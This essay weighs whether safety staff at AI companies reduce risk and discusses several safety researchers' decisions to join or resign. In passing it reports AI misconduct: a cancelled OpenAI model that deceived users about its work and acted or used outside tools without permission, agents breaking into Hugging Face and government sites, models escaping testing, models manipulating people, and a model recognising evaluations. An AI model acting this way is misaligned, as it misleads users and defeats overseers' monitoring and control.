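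Some of the best-informed critics also learned what they know by working at the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo could describe how OpenAI treated its safety researchers because he had worked alongside them. According to the academic, he had to give up 85% of his family's wealth, at least temporarily, to be free to criticise OpenAI, and few employees would do the same. A professor with no shares in the company could have criticised it without that sacrifice, but would have known much less about how it treated its researchers.

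If 80,000 Hours drew job-seekers away from universities and government, the effect was probably strongest before August 2024, when it added both to the review as alternatives to a company job.

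## What have safety staff achieved inside the companies, and why have some left?

80,000 Hours' advice depends on the factual claim that the right person in the right job can reduce the risk an AI company creates. Events since late 2025 are a better test of that claim than the 2024 departures from OpenAI, because safety staff seem to have got what they wanted in some of the more recent cases.

Confirming that safety staff made a difference requires evidence that they brought about a safer decision, and that whoever would otherwise have had their jobs would have been less likely to do so. Outsiders can usually see the decision but have to guess at the rest, because companies rarely announce who argued for what.

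### The model OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal tests, according to the Wall Street Journal report that broke the news, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and didn't always tell users honestly what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

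Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users about its work. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* adds that the news came shortly before OpenAI's developer conference, where the company has often presented new products.

This is the best public evidence for 80,000 Hours' claim. OpenAI had a more capable model nearly ready to sell but gave up the launch because of what its own researchers found. Zeff called such a decision rare. The decision also reflects well on Safety Systems, the part of OpenAI Barnes was most cautious about in 2024 because safety work there could blend into product work.

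That overlap also makes the case less conclusive. Few businesses want an AI agent that uses services without permission and then misdescribes what it did, so a product manager with no interest in catastrophic risk might also have cancelled the release. A model that customers loved but safety staff thought dangerous would be a harder test. It's unclear from the news reports whether managers resisted the researchers or agreed with them at once.

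The cancellation may not have harmed OpenAI much either. Gangwar noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the cancellation. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. Customers therefore waited perhaps a month longer than planned for an improved model.

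Cancelling a release also does little to reduce the risk from models still inside the company. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. An unreleased model played a key role, and OpenAI didn't find out for a week, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI then stopped training new models for two weeks, monitored its agents more closely and isolated its test environments better. In August it paused some work again after finding that GPT-6 Astra might pose critical cybersecurity risks, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported.

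OpenAI says in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that it monitors everything the model does inside the company, including its written reasoning, and that an alignment evaluation can stop staff from using the model at all. Only insiders can build and run checks like these. If the checks work, they may matter more than the cancelled release, since a model can do damage before any customer sees it. But OpenAI made its July changes only after a break-in that its existing monitoring had missed.

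IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents got into US and Australian government websites in ways it hadn't intended. The news reports don't connect those incidents with GPT-6.1 Astra, so the cancellation can't be credited with removing the model responsible.

### Research that reached Anthropic's products

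Anthropic has put some of its interpretability research to use. In "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote that researchers there have developed tools that translate some of a model's internal activity into text, and that these tools are becoming the basis of monitors the company runs on its models in production. Todd and Shah had argued that employees are especially useful for turning a good idea into a working safeguard. An outside group couldn't have done that here without Anthropic's cooperation.

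Lindsey said the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The team has also moved from its original aim of explaining neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. To judge how much the monitors reduce risk, an outsider would need to know what they have caught that simpler checks missed, and how often they miss things.

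Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's work with a Claude Sonnet model that could recognise when researchers were testing it. This ability can spoil a safety test, because the model might behave better during it. Anthropic's researchers got better results by adjusting the model's internal activity than by using more complex methods. Nanda's team now tests its methods on measurable tasks linked to concrete safety goals, and no longer aims to understand a model completely.

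These examples strengthen the argument about access, because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights and outsiders couldn't have adjusted its internal activity in the same way. But if both teams have moved towards work that helps with today's models, people who want to attempt a complete explanation may find more room for it at a university or nonprofit.

### Why Carlsmith joined

Carlsmith explains in unusual detail why someone who considers Anthropic dangerous would work there. He took the job in November 2025 to help design Claude's "model spec", which sets out the character and behaviour the company wants from its AI.

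Carlsmith thought he was especially well placed to help write the AI's instructions. He gives some weight to the main objection to this work, that better instructions may not help much if the danger comes from AI that ignores them. But he thinks an obedient AI could also cause a catastrophe, much as King Midas suffered from getting exactly what he asked for. The instructions could also matter for other risks, such as people using AI to seize power.

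He is less confident about the company itself. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a frontier company can do useful things that others can't, and Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. For example, it could support regulation or share evidence of danger that only a developer would have. But he is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing such things when they would seriously hurt its business. Like 80,000 Hours, he doesn't think a company's overall effect settles whether to take a job there. He knows people who work at more harmful institutions and thinks they are right to do so.

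In the same post, he estimates a double-digit percentage chance that this technology will destroy humanity's future. He thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He writes that in a wiser world, nobody would allow Anthropic to try to build it.

One commenter called Carlsmith's post a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and thought he should have worked on an international treaty instead. Another replied that Carlsmith simply disagreed about how strong the objections were. The critic was right to ask about alternatives. Carlsmith said much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but he chose not to explain how he had compared his options, so readers can't check the comparison that 80,000 Hours considers essential.

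He did take precautions. Before he joined, Anthropic agreed that he could publish freely under his own name, except that he would need its approval for writing about his work there. If he can't write as much as he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. He also plans to keep his spending low enough that neither quitting nor a fall in the value of Anthropic's shares would cause him hardship. This is close to what the career review recommends.

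Carlsmith's reasoning shows that a careful person can believe the worst about the technology and still have a coherent reason to join. But he published it before he started, so what he says about his influence is a forecast. Testing that forecast would require knowing which parts of the model spec he changed and whether Claude behaves better as a result.

### Coxon, Benton and Robinson

Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 attracted far more attention than the others, but it is the least informative about safety jobs. He spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so someone following 80,000 Hours' advice would probably have turned down his job.

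Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure around it, though he didn't call it fake, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. PBS reported his view that both companies care more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. He told Time magazine that many colleagues had accepted the race as a fact and concentrated on making their own work as safe as they could, even if they thought there was a decent chance of everything spinning out of control.

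If he is right, a safety researcher at Anthropic may improve a particular safeguard without affecting how fast the company builds more powerful AI. That would justify some safety jobs, but it would undermine the hope that worried employees can steer the company.

Benton's departure is better evidence, because he had worked on Anthropic's safety team. He left in late August, about two weeks after Anthropic publicly insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Benton thinks Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face partly through luck. Anthropic's own models had manipulated people on the internet. He expects much worse if progress continues at this pace and companies don't prioritize safety more.

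He joined METR because outsiders can't see what is happening inside the companies. A company could lose control of its AI without the public knowing, and he doubts that politicians will restrain the industry while they can't see its most advanced work. He wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report near misses as well as accidents, and let independent assessors check whether they keep to their safety policies. He also points out that companies might break competition law by agreeing with each other to slow down, so they would need legal protection.

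Benton left Anthropic because he thought independent checks could change the incentives of every company, which no single employee can do. He didn't call his research there useless. His years at the company presumably made him more useful to METR, so his career supports 80,000 Hours' argument about career capital, but it doesn't support the claim that safety staff should stay indefinitely.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, explained his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. He said AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough", and that OpenAI moved from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care. He blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule, and wanted the kind of rigour people expect at a nuclear power plant, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports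 quits* (2026).

Robinson mainly criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are getting bigger as the models become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the passage from a TechCrunch report. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures. This doesn't address his objection, because a company can fix every fault it finds and still discover the next one too late.

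His essay came out five days after the news that OpenAI had cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The cancellation suggests that OpenAI won't release just anything, but it also fits his description of trial and error fairly well. OpenAI found out only after building the model that it was worse than its predecessor on honesty and obedience, though this time it found out before the public did.

Robinson saw the evidence for a dozen launches, so he was in a good position to judge. But he described a general pattern, as Coxon and Benton did, and none of the three is known to have published a case in which safety staff recommended stopping a particular release and managers overruled them. Confidentiality may be the reason, but outsiders still have only an experienced employee's opinion and little they can check.

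### Those who stay and warn

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, largely agreed with Coxon. He replied: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He also said Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence, as The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reported. He puts the chance that AI will kill everyone above 10%. Benton, whom Hubinger managed, vouches for his sincerity and notes that Hubinger was working on these problems long before there was money in them.

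Hubinger's example shows that employees don't inevitably absorb a comforting company view or keep their doubts private. Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith named Hubinger and Ethan Perez as people whose work there seemed to him to do good. But Anthropic can let researchers voice warnings without changing its plans, and it may even benefit, because candid employees make a company look trustworthy to recruits.

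In July 2026, more than 1,100 people working at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* covered both the letter and the news that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped internal testing. Signing with a thousand others is much safer than criticising an employer alone, so the signatories probably included people who would otherwise have kept their concerns to themselves.

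In September the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, joined other industry leaders in a letter calling for slower AI development. Pressure from staff may have contributed, but so may the summer's break-ins, the public reaction to Coxon, or the expectation that governments were about to act anyway. A call for everyone to slow down also requires little of a company until its competitors agree. Although the letter is good evidence that worry is widespread inside the companies, it only weakly suggests that worried employees changed what the companies do.

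Benton says his former colleagues believe that less conscientious people will take their places if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. The first concern is the replaceability argument, and its strength depends on the job. Anthropic could probably replace a capable pretraining engineer with another who would do much the same work, but a replacement for Hubinger who was less worried than he is might set an easier test for the next model.

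### Bengio's call to leave

In his open letter of 8 October, Bengio concedes that people who stay have "real reasons to continue", chiefly that they have vastly more information and resources for doing good than the public does. He doesn't condemn them, but he still asks them to leave because he thinks their efforts aren't slowing the race enough and can conflict with a company's main aim of releasing its next model.

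Bengio also rejects the usual justification for racing. Each American company says it must build self-improving AI first because only it would use the technology morally, and all of them say the United States must beat China to it. Bengio replies that no company and neither country is prepared to build such AI safely, so it matters little which is first.

Even if Bengio is right about the race, his conclusion doesn't follow for every job. The case for security work, for example, doesn't depend on slowing the race. His argument is stronger against people who joined hoping that a careful company would restrain itself or its rivals.

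The effect of leaving also depends on how many people do it. If all the safety staff at OpenAI resigned in the same week, the company might have to stop work, and governments would notice. OpenAI would probably replace a single evaluator who resigned, and the next model might be tested slightly less well. Bengio addresses his letter to everyone, but each reader can decide only whether to resign themselves. Someone persuaded by him might reasonably want to know whether colleagues would leave too.

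In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and the governments of Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to it. He writes that what LawZero and similar groups lack is time and people like his readers. He therefore has an interest in where those readers work, though not the same kind as an employee with shares has. Offering an alternative also makes his advice more practical than a simple call to quit, at least for people whose skills LawZero can use.

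### Senior people and other employers

Geoffrey Irving led safety research at OpenAI and DeepMind before he moved to the British government's AI Security Institute. He argues that a senior post in government or a nonprofit can matter more than another senior hire at a company. Unlike Bengio's argument, this could be true even if every safety job at Anthropic did a great deal of good.

The main argument for working at a government institute instead is that experienced safety researchers are scarcer there. Anthropic already employs many of the best-known people in alignment, so another experienced researcher would join a team with plenty of leaders. At a government institute, the same person might start a research programme that wouldn't otherwise exist, or be the only one able to tell a minister that a company's safety evidence is weak. Companies also can't credibly inspect themselves, so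 outside inspectors are needed who understand the technology as well as the companies' own staff do.

Carlsmith accepts much of this. He considers Anthropic's absorption of so much of the field's talent a real concern, since people who all work in one place may come to think alike and become reluctant to criticise their employer. He admits that he is adding to the problem, but thinks working there is worth it because he can do his particular work notably better at Anthropic than elsewhere. An experienced researcher without such a specific reason would find it hard to reject Irving's argument.

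This argument is weaker for junior applicants, who can't yet lead a government team and may learn faster among Anthropic's many specialists. There is also some reason for caution because Irving's institute competes with the companies for staff. But he has worked both in government and at the companies, which few people who advise on this question have done.

### Who is free to speak

People who have left these companies can speak fairly freely about life inside them, while current staff have their pay, shares and friends to consider. This makes nearly all the testimony less reliable, so an applicant who hears only praise from current staff and only complaints from former staff can't simply average the two.

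Coxon quit two months before he would have owned any of his shares, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This answers a common suspicion that warnings of extinction are advertising, because they make a company's product sound immensely powerful. Colleagues with more shares could lose more money by quitting.

Contracts and discipline can silence people too. Like OpenAI, Anthropic once used secret non-disparagement agreements. Carlsmith, who criticises the practice, says the company has dropped them and no longer enforces the old ones. In 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted with three safety researchers over an alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Whether or not the allegation is true, their former colleagues now have another reason to be careful about what they say. Bot Mutiny, which mentions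 the Journal's report, found no reported link between these departures and Robinson's resignation.

Those who leave aren't typical either. They tend to be the most worried or the most disappointed, and they have just given up a lot to leave, so they will want to defend the decision. People who leave contentedly, for example to look after a child, seldom write essays about it. Successes are also hard to publicise, because a researcher who persuades a manager to delay a training run usually can't tell anyone outside the company. The public may therefore hear about one failure years before it hears about many improvements.

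Resignations are therefore a bad measure of what safety staff think of their work. Two companies might each have 100 safety staff. At the first, 20 people think their work is futile, and one in ten of them resigns in public. At the second, 60 people think so, but their shares are worth more and only one in thirty of them resigns in public. Outsiders would see two resignations at each company, even though three times as many people at the second think their work is futile.

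Hubinger had little to gain by admitting that his employer has no plan for superintelligence, so his admission deserves more weight than a current employee's assurance that all is well. Benton's statement that many safety researchers at AI companies want to do what is right for the world also deserves more weight, because he had just left and had no need to flatter them.

Applicants can also ask a current and a former team member for facts instead of overall verdicts, such as a decision that the team's work changed and one that went against the team. If the two accounts roughly match, the members' different incentives matter much less. If neither person can name a decision the team changed, the applicant should doubt that adding one more recruit would change future decisions.
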